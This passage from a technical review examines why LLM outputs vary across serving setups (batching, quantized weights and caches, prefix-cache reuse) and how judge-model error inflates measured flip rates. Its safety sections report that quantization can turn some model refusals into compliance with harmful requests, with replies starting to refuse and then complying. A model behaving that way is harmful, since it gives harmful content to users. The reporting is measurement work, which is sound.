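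A judge model with 14 billion parameters graded all the replies in the stress test, and Kaya labelled 800 of them by hand without knowing which version had written them. The judge and Kaya agreed on an estimated 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for the three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harm in 21.1% of replies and Kaya found it in 38.3%. Many of this model's replies began with something like a refusal, then started to comply, and hit the 128-token limit at about that point. The judge tended to mark a reply as harmful only if harmful content had appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. They disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that reached the limit and on 12.9% of those that ended before it.

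Automatic graders can do better on easier material. Xu and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier to grade replies of up to 256 tokens. Its agreement with human labels was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Kaya's judge scored between 0.50 and 0.60. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of judge models against 6,642 human-verified labels, argues that the usual checks on judges don't account for how much replies differ between models and how attacks distort them. A good score on one set of replies may therefore not carry over to another.

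The judge can also be random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusals flipped across random seeds at rates of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could label the same text differently on different runs. Some of the 7.8% may therefore come from the judge.

Grading error can produce flips even when behaviour never changes. If a grader mislabels each reply with probability e, independently in the two runs, then

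flip rate from grading error alone = 2e(1 − e).

A grader error rate of about 14% would produce the 23.85% flip rate in Vitale's migration. Among 520 prompts, that would mean about 62 flips in each direction, close to the 65 and 59 that Vitale counted. Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes on similar texts, so their error rate would have to be higher than 14% to produce as many flips. A higher rate is plausible, since Kaya's judge disagreed with the human labels on 10% to 22% of replies.

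The number of unsafe replies is also suspicious. For 59 prompts to go from unsafe to safe, the old server must have given at least 59 unsafe replies, or 11.3%. Yet Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to only 2.0% of JailbreakBench prompts in Pape and colleagues' vLLM test. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on AdvBench, the source of Vitale's example, and found that even a 3-bit KV cache turned only 1.7% of its refusals into compliance. In Vitale's migration, at least 14.1% of the safe replies became unsafe (65 out of at most 461). Lowering the cache's precision is different from moving to a new GPU with FP8, but a 3-bit format is much less precise than an 8-bit one.

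Vitale's grader may still have been right. The published example is a real change in behaviour, and an unusual prompt template could also have made the model comply more often. The rate at which the 516 human safety annotations agreed with the automatic labels would show how much of the 23.85% to believe, but neither Vitale's slides nor the abstract reports it.

### From one in 600 to one in four

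Vitale's rate for the migration is about 150 times Kadadekar's corrected rate for batching. Some of the gap is expected, because moving to FP8 changes the numbers themselves. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), which tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, switching engines at FP16 changed the top token on 0.4% of the questions, and moving from BF16 to FP8 weights changed it on 3.6%. Kadadekar also reports that quantization had much larger effects than batching in related tests on the same serving stack.

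Models also differ widely. Xu and colleagues found that an FP8 cache in vLLM turned 7.1% of a Qwen model's refusals into compliance with the E4M3 variant and 30.3% with the coarser E5M2 variant. FP8 can therefore produce a double-digit rate, but Llama 3.1 was among the less affected models in their tests, so this explanation fits Vitale's case poorly.

Manual checking accounts for another part of the gap. Kadadekar's 0.16% excludes the 73% of candidate flips that a person rejected, whereas Vitale reports no such correction for the 23.85%. If the same share of Vitale's flips were grading errors, about 6.4% would remain. That is within the 3.0% to 10.1% that Kaya found for 8-bit weights, though Kaya's prompts were deliberately borderline and the 73% comes from a different grader than Vitale's.

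The true rate for the migration is probably well above the rate for batching and below 23.85%. A few people who didn't know which server had produced each reply could read the 124 pairs in the released outputs and count the real flips. They would also need to read a sample of the other 396 pairs, because a grader that misclassifies partial refusals can miss real flips as well as report false ones.

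## Tests on long documents and open-ended conversation

A 100,000-token document lengthens the attention sums and puts more numbers in the cache, but the answer to a question about it may be only a few tokens long. A longer answer gives small numerical differences more chances to move the second-ranked token into first place, even if the prompt is short.

If every step has the same chance h of producing a different token, an answer of T tokens changes with probability

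1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

If the chance of divergence at each token, h, is 0.1%, a 10-token answer changes about 1% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 63% of the time. Reading a long document may raise h, but h would have to rise almost a hundredfold for the 10-token answer to change as often as the 1,000-token answer does at 0.1%.

Answers copied from a document probably have wide logit margins too, because the right words are already in the prompt. Attention takes a weighted average of the stored values, so if most of the weight falls on the passage containing the answer, rounding errors elsewhere in the document have little effect on the result.

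Simple retrieval tests fit this account. *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026) describes a test that hid one fact in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of unrelated text. All five models found it every time, with or without a very heavily compressed cache, so no outcome flipped. *UltraQuant* (2026) reports 99.38% on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, with both a 16-bit and a 4-bit cache. If RULER marks each question right or wrong, at most 1.24% of those outcomes can differ. Vitale's long-context flip rate of 1.55% would be unsurprising for tasks like these.

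Finding several facts at once is harder. In *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 80.4 with one 4-bit cache format and 89.0 with another, called KIVI. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.1 with the first format and 100 with KIVI.

### Compressed weights and long documents

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared BF16 with two 8-bit and three 4-bit formats on five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 8-bit and 4-bit formats all compress the weights, and FP8 also compresses the activations. The retrieval tests used documents of 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, with some of the documents spread across 26 languages. In another test, NoCHA, the models had to tell true claims about a whole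 book from false ones.

The 8-bit formats lost less than one point on average across all tasks, while the 4-bit formats lost 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points. Their retrieval losses grew with document length, and at 128,000 tokens the average loss across models reached 23 points for NF4, the worst format. Results varied widely by model. On the multilingual retrieval test with NF4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Losses were also larger in languages other than English, averaging up to 14 points for the widely used ones, compared with at most 4.6 for English.

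Mekala and colleagues measured accuracy, not flips, but a loss of 59 points means at least 59% of outcomes flipped. NoCHA scores barely fell, but the models averaged only about 30% in BF16, and guessing would give 25%. If both runs scored 30%, as many as 60% of outcomes could still have flipped.

Mekala and colleagues also tested answers of roughly 250 to 650 tokens. The 4-bit formats lowered the factual accuracy of biographies by only 1.3 to 2.1 points, much less than the worst retrieval losses. This small drop is consistent with the argument about answer length, because two biographies can differ in every sentence and be equally accurate. However, Llama 3.1 70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of its biographies in BF16 and 52% with NF4, so at least 23% must have changed from giving facts to giving none.

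The FP8 models ran on H100 GPUs because the A100s used for the other formats don't support FP8, so their results include any effect of changing the GPU.

### Compressed caches and long documents

*SplitZip* (2026), *D-Quant* (2026), *PatternKV* (2025) and *KVLinC* (2025) compare 16-bit caches with compressed ones. LongBench and LongBench-v2 are collections of long-document tasks.

| Source | Test and model | Compressed cache | 16-bit score | Compressed score |
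|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SplitZip* | LongBench-v2, Qwen3-32B | 8-bit | 43.61 | 42.11 |
| *SplitZip* | LongBench-v2, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8-bit | 32.81 | 28.13 |
| *PatternKV* | LongBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit | 46.59 | 46.41 |
| *KVLinC* | LongBench, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.46-bit (KIVI) | 40.4 | 39.4 |
| *KVLinC* | LongBench, Qwen2.5 3B | 2.46-bit (KIVI) | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| *D-Quant* | RULER up to 128K tokens, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.26-bit | 89.69 | 88.94 |

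The losses with 8-bit caches are unexpectedly larger than those with 2-bit caches, but they may amount to only a few questions. The Qwen3-32B scores match 58 and 56 right answers out of 133, and the Qwen3-30B-A3B scores match 21 and 18 out of 64. If those were the sample sizes, the differences are two and three questions. *SplitZip* also reports a fall from 50.00% to 35.71% on difficult programming problems, which would be two problems if there were 14. Scores fell in all five comparisons in that test, which is some evidence that the loss is real but doesn't show how large it is.

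Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. With KIVI, Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.1 points on summarising government reports but gained 4.5 on 2WikiMQA, a question-answering task. Its score on TriviaQA, which needs only a short answer, fell by 0.2. *PatternKV* likewise finds almost no loss on long documents at 4 bits, but still finds a gap when models write long chains of thought. Both results suggest that long outputs are more vulnerable than long inputs, although Qwen2.5 3B also lost 11.6 points on a retrieval task with KIVI.

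Length still matters if the compression is poor. On RULER, the method in *D-Quant* stayed close to BF16 from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, while most competing methods got worse quickly. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) reports that a 4-bit cache outscored vLLM's 8-bit cache on a mix of tasks that included long documents.

Some models fail even without a long document. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that reasoning models from the Qwen2 family collapse under an 8-bit cache unless the first layer is left uncompressed. A Qwen2.5 model scored 1.6% on MATH500 with vLLM's 8-bit cache. In Rane's tests of a Qwen3 model on short tasks, the same kind of cache flipped only 3.36% of grades.

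### Rebuilding a cache from the same text

*Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) counted changes in individual answers on prompts of about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5 wrote three attempts at a difficult science question and then merged them into one answer. Lorup paused the model just before the merge and continued from two caches, the one it had built while writing and one made by processing the same tokens again in a single pass.

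In BF16, the two continuations differed on 166 of 200 questions, and their grades differed on 20, a flip rate of 10%. Accuracy differed by one point. Repeating either method gave identical text, so there was no run-to-run noise. When Lorup repeated the comparison in FP32 with the same prompts, the two continuations matched on every question.

Lorup then swapped the caches. In all 67 cases where the continuations differed, the text followed the cache the model received. The cache therefore contained the small numerical differences, which could affect every later token.

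### Cache reuse in multi-turn episodes

An AI agent that uses software tools sends its whole transcript back to the model at every step, so prefix caching, which reuses stored results, avoids much of the computation. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) switched prefix caching on and off for 80 episodes of a tool-use benchmark, each with about ten requests. Requests used greedy decoding and ran one at a time to remove any effect of batching. The cache stayed at 16 bits even when the model's weights used fewer.

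Repeating the workload with reuse off reproduced every token in all ten configurations. The table compares runs with and without reuse for Qwen2.5 7B in llama.cpp. The episode rates are averages over ten random orderings, and the last two columns come from single GSM8K problems.

| Weights | Episodes that diverged | GSM8K texts that changed | GSM8K grades that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (F16) | 37.4% | 3.5% | 0 of 200 |
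| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 59.5% | 44.5% | 4 of 200 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 82.5% | 45.4% | 12 of 500 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_M) | 77.1% | 48.0% | 3 of 200 |

An episode counts as divergent if even one token differs. If each of ten independent requests changed 3.5% of the time, 30% of episodes would diverge, not far below the 37.4% observed at 16 bits. The comparison is rough because tool calls differ from mathematics answers, but it suggests that much of the higher rate comes from having more requests.

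A difference between runs has larger consequences in a multi-turn episode. Suppose an agent has to find a report and email it. In one run it searches for "budget" and gets two files, and in the other it searches for "annual budget" and gets one. The search results become part of the next prompt, so the model responds to different text in each run, and more precise arithmetic could no longer bring the runs back together. In Patodiya's tests, the first difference typically came within the first four requests, so it could affect several later ones.

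*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gives the same explanation for a related result. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the variation in GPT-4o's scores by 50% to 80% when the whole task came in one message, but had little effect when a simulated user revealed the task over several turns. The experiment did not separate the effect of the serving stack from other possible causes.

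Patodiya also investigated why quantized weights made divergence more common. Near-ties between the top two tokens were only about 1.2 times as common at 3 bits as at 16, but reusing the cache changed the logit margin by 4.9 times as much. Patodiya then converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4% on the same episode orders, so the kernels for quantized weights caused most of the increase, rather than the rounded weights. Those kernels round the activations to 8 bits, but Patodiya did not establish whether that step was responsible. On vLLM, cache reuse changed 53.8% and 62.5% of episodes for two models at 16 bits, but Patodiya did not test quantized weights there.

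A second cache in llama.cpp, which stores whole conversations and is on by default, also caused variation. With reuse on, repeating the 4-bit workload changed 38.8% of the episodes when this cache was active and 1.2% when it was off. Restoring the same cache contents reproduced the same output, so the server wasn't random, but a user cannot see or control what earlier requests left in its memory.

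The finding that accuracy held is based only on the GSM8K problems. Across five configurations, including one with a 14-billion-parameter model, 20 of 1,300 grades flipped (1.5%). Thirteen flips favoured cache reuse and seven went against it, a net gain of 0.46 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. On the agent benchmark, the models completed only 1.2% to 18.8% of episodes, too few to show whether reuse affected success. Neither Lorup nor Patodiya found the consistent accuracy advantage for cached generation that Chodavarapu and Xu reported, which adds to the doubts about that result.

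Patodiya's initial grader also shows how easily a scoring rule can create flips. It accepted only the answer format requested in the prompt and marked 13% to 37% of replies wrong for formatting alone. Regrading the stored text cut the number of flips to about a quarter of the original count.

### Replies without an answer key

Conversation has no answer key to correct against. Suppose a user asks when to water a houseplant, and two runs produce these replies:

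- "Water it when the top inch of soil feels dry."
- "Wait until the top inch of soil is dry, then water it."

Suppose two replies give the same advice, but a judge model that scores each one separately gives the first 8 out of 10 and the second 7. The reply has then changed when measured by judge score, but not when measured by the advice it gives.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact text | Changed |
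| Word overlap (shared words divided by all distinct words) | 8/14, or 0.57 |
| Meaning, as a careful reader would judge it | Unchanged |
| Pairwise preference, with ties allowed | Should be a tie |
| Judge's score, with 8 as the pass mark | Flipped from pass to fail |

The scores may differ by chance rather than because of the wording. If the judge has a 70% chance of giving either reply an 8 and a 30% chance of giving it a 7, two scores will differ 42% of the time, even for the same reply. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes a test for sensitivity to presentation, using pairs of answers that have the same substance but differ in citation-like formatting. The correct verdict for each pair is a tie.

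In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), language model judges at temperature 1 were 86% consistent across repeated trials on the same items, and different judges agreed 76% of the time. Averaging scores reduces this variation. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini judged 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were just 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but that was still about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

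When a judge chooses between two replies, their order can also affect its choice. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on search results and found that swapping the order of two passages changed the preference in about 24% to over 45% of pairs. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a Gemma judge saw replies in both orders and its votes split evenly in 240 cases. In 232 of those cases, it had kept choosing the same position.

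A researcher could also count most response pairs as unchanged using a judge's scores, but nearly all of the same pairs as changed using that judge's direct comparisons. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave identical scores to about 67% of response pairs. When it directly compared the tied pairs in which a reference measure rated one response higher, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time.

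Human votes can't serve as an answer key either. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, called a tie in a median of 11.4% of comparisons, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 2,351 comparisons in which three judge models each picked a winner. All three judges disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of these comparisons, but each vote came from one user, who may have had an unusual preference.

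### Measured changes in chat replies

There is little evidence on chat itself. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated open-ended prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. For GPT-4o mini, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24, and word overlap between runs averaged 0.89. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 0.09 and 0.97.

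The first figure is the ratio of distinct texts to runs, but Nicholson interprets it as GPT-4o mini giving a different output about a quarter of the time. Seven distinct texts in 30 runs would give a ratio of about 0.24. Two randomly chosen runs would then differ 37% of the time if one text appeared 24 times and the others once each, but 89% of the time if all seven were about equally common. The study measured only wording, so it doesn't show how often the advice changed.

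*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measures meaning in long conversations between models. Repeated conversations still differed in meaning at temperature 0, and for two models they differed more at temperature 0 than at some higher temperatures. The experiment did not separate the effects of the serving stack from other causes.

Vitale recommends allowing 3% to 5% drift for mathematics and chat but reports no measured rate for chat. Researchers could not check that limit using single verdicts from a judge that gives different verdicts on 14% of identical replies. The judge would have to score each stored reply several times so that researchers could separate changes in the replies from changes in the scoring.

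## Token-level measurements: why some tasks are more sensitive than others

Counting changed tokens avoids the grading problem, because two tokens either match or they don't. It also makes tasks easier to compare, since neither the length of an answer nor the choice of grader affects the chance of a change at a single step.

### When rounding changes a token

Greedy decoding selects the runner-up token only if the new arithmetic changes the margin g by an amount δ such that g + δ < 0.

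Suppose the leading token scores 18.25 and the runner-up 18.125. BF16 numbers of this size are 0.125 apart, so the margin is one step. If both scores fall by a step, the margin and the token stay the same. If only the leader falls, the two tie and the engine's tie-breaking rule determines the token. If the leader falls by a step and the runner-up rises by one, the margin changes by δ = −0.25 to −0.125, and the token changes. As long as no score can move by more than one step, the token can't change when the margin is above 0.25. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Rodolà, 2026) gives the same rule for compressed models, where the top result is sure to stay first only if the gap exceeds twice the largest rounding error.

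Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this on Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16. They ran Wikipedia passages alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 positions. Running the passages alone a second time changed nothing. Batching changed 62 top tokens (0.19%), all at positions with a margin below 0.05. None of the 31,235 positions with wider margins changed.

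But a thin margin doesn't guarantee a change. Of the 1,405 positions with margins below 0.05, 1,343 kept their top token. About half of all perturbations were exactly zero because the underlying error was too small to change a 16-bit number. Some of the others widened the margin.

The number format largely determines the size of the perturbation. On an NVIDIA L4 GPU, across the same number of positions, FP32 produced no changes, FP16 produced 45 and BF16 produced 320. BF16's steps are eight times as wide as FP16's, and its typical perturbation was about eight times as large. Varying the batch size from 2 to 64 changed the typical perturbation by only 3%. Batch sizes 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, which suggests that the library used the same order of addition for all three.

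Batching changed the margin at more than half of the positions in 256-token passages, but at none in 512-token passages, at any batch size tested. The kernels for the 512-token shape happened to be batch-invariant, so testing only passages of that length would have made the model look deterministic.

### Token probabilities

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs, whether or not the token changes. Four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answered ten MMLU questions 50 times each and explained their answers, with other questions in the same batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, so the difference comes from converting them to probabilities.

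With only two candidate tokens, the leader's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the margin. At a margin of 0 it is 50%, and widening the margin by 0.1 raises it to 52.5%. At a margin of 5, the same increase raises it from 99.33% to 99.39%.

Under greedy decoding, not every token with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 is at risk of changing. A token at 80% with a single rival at 20% has a logit margin of about 1.4, while 99.9% of perturbations in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 test were no larger than 0.375. The full 0.1 to 0.9 range matters more at temperatures above 0, where a small shift in probability can change which token the engine draws.

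Fu and colleagues found similar variation on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei, and in Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They therefore suggest that models differ in stability because some are less certain of their tokens or write longer answers, rather than because their arithmetic is noisier. However, they found that variation grew with batch size, which conflicts with the 3% that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured. The two experiments used different models, texts and measures, and neither explains the disagreement.

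### Lower precision reaches wider margins

A precision change produces larger perturbations, so it can overturn more confident choices. In Blagojevich and Sunderland's smaller decision model, the most confident choice that the mild 8-bit format Q8_0 overturned had a probability of 0.663. The corresponding probability was 0.867 for FP8, and 0.941 and 0.969 for the two 4-bit formats.

Quantization also changes near-ties more often than batching does. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested 4-bit weights and activations on two diffusion language models, which fill in several positions at once. On grade-school mathematics, 47% of the choices with margins below 0.1 changed in one model and 51% in the other, about what a coin toss would give. In the batching test, only 4.4% of the choices with the smallest margins changed.

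Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose a simple rule for predicting these flips. As *Sirius-Tiamat* describes it, quantization changes a margin m to roughly

m′ ≈ c·m + b,

where c is usually below 1. With c = 0.9 and b = −0.2, for example, a margin of 3 becomes 2.5 and the decision stands. A margin of 0.2 becomes −0.02 and the decision flips. Wu and colleagues report that the fitted line predicts flip rates for 16 language models.

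*Sirius-Tiamat* includes an independent test on a model that makes each decision in a single pass. A line fitted to half of 1,494 synthetic questions predicted the flip rate on the other half to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width. Felicio also found that the number of thin margins predicts token changes well, with a median measured rate between 0.93 and 1.09 times the prediction, depending on the text.

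Single-pass decisions are useful for testing whether margins explain differences between tasks, because every answer has the same length. Only 4% of questions from the *Sirius-Tiamat* model's own task family had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of questions from public datasets. The same compression flipped more decisions on the public datasets, and the difference in margins explains much of that gap.

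Rodolà's comparison of classification and document search supports the same conclusion. Compressed models that kept their classification accuracy still changed the top search result for 14% to 46% of queries. Training a classifier separates the correct class's score from the others, but nothing similarly separates the scores of the top two documents.

### How often a step changes

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured token changes during generation on three benchmarks. It compared requests in BF16 batches with a deterministic reference run and counted steps only up to the first difference, because after that the two runs continue different texts.

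| Model | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51% | 0.32% | 0.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.27% | 0.86% | 0.67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84% | 0.61% | 0.47% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 1.09% | 1.02% | 1.16% |

In Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics steps are less fragile than programming steps. In all five models, tokens changed more often on HumanEval than on GSM8K, and in four models they also changed more often on HumanEval than on MATH500. Graded answers usually show the opposite pattern, flipping more often in mathematics than in code. The extra flips in mathematics must therefore come from longer answers or from what happens after a token changes.

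The rates also differ surprisingly little between tasks. Within each model, the highest rate is less than twice the lowest, while answers can differ in length tenfold or more.

The margins fit the earlier condition. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 1.07 tokens (including the top token itself) scored within 0.25 of the top at stable steps, compared with 2.13 at steps that changed. In all four ordinary instruction models, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. In the DeepSeek model, about 10% of replacements ranked below 50th. Rounding doesn't easily explain this, so something else may have contributed to the model's higher rates.

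### From one step to a whole answer

If each step has an independent chance p of changing, an answer of n tokens changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the earlier formula for answer length. At Llama-3.2-1B's MATH500 rate of 0.36% per step, the probability is about 4% for 10 tokens, 51% for 200 and 97% for 1,000.

The formula fits Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's GSM8K results almost exactly. Their fine-tuned Qwen model wrote answers averaging 119 tokens to 256 questions, and batching changed 197 steps, or about 0.65% of all steps. At that rate, the formula predicts that 54% of the answers will change, and 53.8% did. They trained a second version of the model to have fewer thin margins. Its answers were slightly longer, and batching changed 128 steps. The formula predicts that 39% of its answers will change, and 38.1% did. Because answer length barely differed between the versions, this is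 also good evidence that thin margins cause changes.

The formula often overestimates how many texts change. In Rane's experiment, reordering the requests changed 29% of the texts. At 0.36% per step, the formula gives that share for answers of only 95 tokens, which is short for worked mathematics, although Rane's model may have had a lower rate per step.

One reason is that thin margins cluster in some answers. Suppose half of the answers have no risky steps and the other half have a rate of 0.72%. The average is still 0.36%, but only about half of the 1,000-token answers would change. Moving risk between steps within the same answer, however, leaves its chance of at least one change nearly the same.

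Correlated noise has a similar effect, concentrating the changes in fewer answers than independent noise would. When the batch size goes from 32 to 64, one request may get exactly the same arithmetic at every step, while another gets a different order of addition throughout.

The formula also helps explain why 8-bit formats hardly raised Rane's flip rate on MATH500 but raised it about sevenfold on MMLU. Suppose a format increases p from 0.1% to 0.5%. The share of 2,000-token answers that change rises only from 86% to nearly 100%, because most were already changing. For 50-token answers, it rises from 5% to 22%. Rane doesn't give text change rates for each benchmark, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

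### When a changed text changes the grade

The flip rate is the product of two factors:

flip rate = T × G,

where T is the share of texts that change and G is the share of changed texts whose grade changes. Dividing Rane's totals gives G = 1.72/29.0, or 5.9%, for reordered requests, and 3.38/55.4, or 6.1%, for 8-bit weights. These ratios are arithmetic on Rane's figures. Rane does not report them. With batch-invariant kernels, they are 6.7% for the 8-bit cache and 6.2% for 8-bit weights.

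These ratios combine results from five benchmarks, and individual tasks differ. On MATH500, using 8-bit weights flipped 7.1% of the grades, so G must be at least 7.1% for that benchmark, even if every text changed.

If each changed text were a fresh attempt and all questions were equally hard, Rane's accuracy of 86% would give a G of about 24%. The actual G is lower, partly because the model almost always solves or almost always fails some questions, and a fresh attempt at those rarely changes the grade.

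Most changed texts still give the same final answer. Reordering changed the answer on 3.57% of items, or about 12% of the changed texts. Only about half of the changed answers received a different grade. The rest include moves from one wrong answer to another and probably programs that differ in wording but get the same test result. Counting changed answers instead of changed grades would roughly double the reported rate, even though the model's behaviour would be the same.

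### Separating length from thin margins

Rane tested whether margins could predict which items flip, using the 10th-percentile margin across the steps of each answer. This margin predicted flips under the exact features with an AUC of 0.89. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen flipped item as riskier than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 10% of answers with the smallest margins contained 70% of the flips.

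Answer length alone did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.88. The margin and the logarithm of the length have a correlation of −0.76. A hard problem may both lengthen the answer and reduce the margin at each step, so Rane's exploratory analysis can't establish which predictor matters more.

Some of the predictive power of length and margin comes from differences between benchmarks. MATH500 has 15% of the questions and about half of the flips. A calculation from Rane's figures gives an AUC of about 0.75 for ranking every question by its benchmark's average flip rate alone. Length and margin do better, so they probably also help distinguish questions within a benchmark.

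Margins predicted the flips caused by 8-bit formats less well, with an AUC of 0.78, because those formats also flip items with moderate margins. The smallest margin in an answer was also a poor predictor. It was exactly zero for 38% of items because the engine reported scores with only BF16 precision.

Chu and colleagues' rates help separate the two explanations. If the chance of a change per step differs by less than a factor of two between mathematics and code, large differences in how many texts change are more likely due to answer length. For single decisions, length is constant, so any differences must come from the margins.

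### Connecting words and digits

A text's grade also depends on which token changes. *ReQAT* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 1.5 million tokens from reasoning models, grouped by entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability among candidate tokens. The low-entropy tokens, which the model predicted confidently, were mostly digits and operators. High-entropy tokens make up roughly a fifth of reasoning models' output and included many connecting words and phrases.

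Four-bit noise can change the top choice when the model is uncertain about a token, but when the model is confident, it mainly makes random sampling more likely to pick a different token. Most changes under greedy decoding should therefore affect phrasing rather than arithmetic, which fits the low value of G. *ReSET* (2026) describes a 4-bit model in which an error at the word "four" led to a wrong final answer. It attributes much of the damage to sampling errors at digits and operators, so its findings don't transfer directly to greedy decoding.

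Connecting words such as "Wait" and "But" can start a new line of reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that such words were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that low-bit weights made a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write longer reasoning, especially on questions it had answered correctly in BF16. Lower precision can therefore increase both the number of steps and the chance of a change at each one.

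A decisive token can come late in a mathematical solution. In Rane's example, the texts matched for the first 46%, and then one added word led to a different result.

### The five workloads

Long answers explain much of the instability in mathematics, but not all of Vitale's average flip rate of 16.74%. Even if every text changed, G must be at least 16.74%, nearly three times the value in Rane's data. Lower accuracy could explain this, because G is highest when a model solves a question about half the time. So could larger interventions, including differences in software settings that alter much more than one word. Yuan and colleagues' reasoning models had both long answers and intermediate accuracy on AIME, so large changes in their scores are unsurprising.

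For code, shorter answers probably matter more than wider margins, since Chu and colleagues found that programming steps changed at least as often as mathematics steps in most models. Tests also ignore many changes, such as a renamed variable. These two factors still don't easily explain Vitale's 0.09% flip rate for code. If a 100-token program has a 0.5% chance of changing at each step in BF16, and starting from FP16 cuts that chance by a factor of seven, as in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test, about 7% of programs would still change. For the flip rate to be 0.09%, only about one in 75 of those changed programs could get a different grade.

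In safety tasks, the opening of a reply usually determines whether the model has refused. If five tokens decided this, and each had a 0.5% chance of changing, about 2.5% of the decisions could change. Kadadekar's manually corrected rate for batching was only 0.16%, which suggests that most prompts have wide margins at those tokens, though borderline prompts do not. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports that, across 50 compressed models and 13 bias benchmarks, uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The researchers also altered the models' uncertainty through further training and regard the result as evidence that uncertainty causes the flips. The higher flip rate for uncertain responses matches the concentration of safety flips among borderline prompts, although bias questions differ from harmful requests.

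Answers to questions about long documents are often only a few tokens long, which keeps T low unless compression damages the model's ability to find the answer. There is also little sign that rounding-order noise grows steadily with position. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's short passages, the typical perturbation varied by only about 5% with position. Chu and colleagues found no measurable drift in cached keys and values before the first changed token. But their estimated trends ranged up to 0.007 per token, which over thousands of tokens would add up to more than the initial deviation of around 1. These tests can't rule out a gradual build-up in a 100,000-token document.

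Chat replies are long enough for their wording to change often. At 0.36% per step, the formula gives a 66% chance of a change in a 300-token reply. G then depends almost entirely on the grader, since an exact comparison counts every change and a good judge of meaning may count very few. The judge's number format also affects the result. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit compression changed 6.37% of the decisions of Qwen2.5-7B acting as a judge, while its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points. For a smaller judge, 37.6% of the decisions changed, compared with the 23.6% predicted by a model of flips based on margins and Gaussian noise. A researcher who compressed the judge between two evaluations could therefore record flips in chat replies that hadn't changed.

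## Observations of hosted services

Most people use language models through a hosted service, where the provider runs the serving stack. The user sees a prompt, a reply and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens.

### What a user can tell from outside

A user who sends the same prompt to the same model name at 9:00 and 15:00, both times at temperature 0, may get different answers for several reasons. The server may have been busier at 15:00, and load changes the order in which the server adds numbers. The provider may have routed the second request to another type of chip or to a server with 8-bit weights. A server may have had a software fault, or the provider may have replaced the model between the two requests. The user can't tell from the two answers alone which of these happened.

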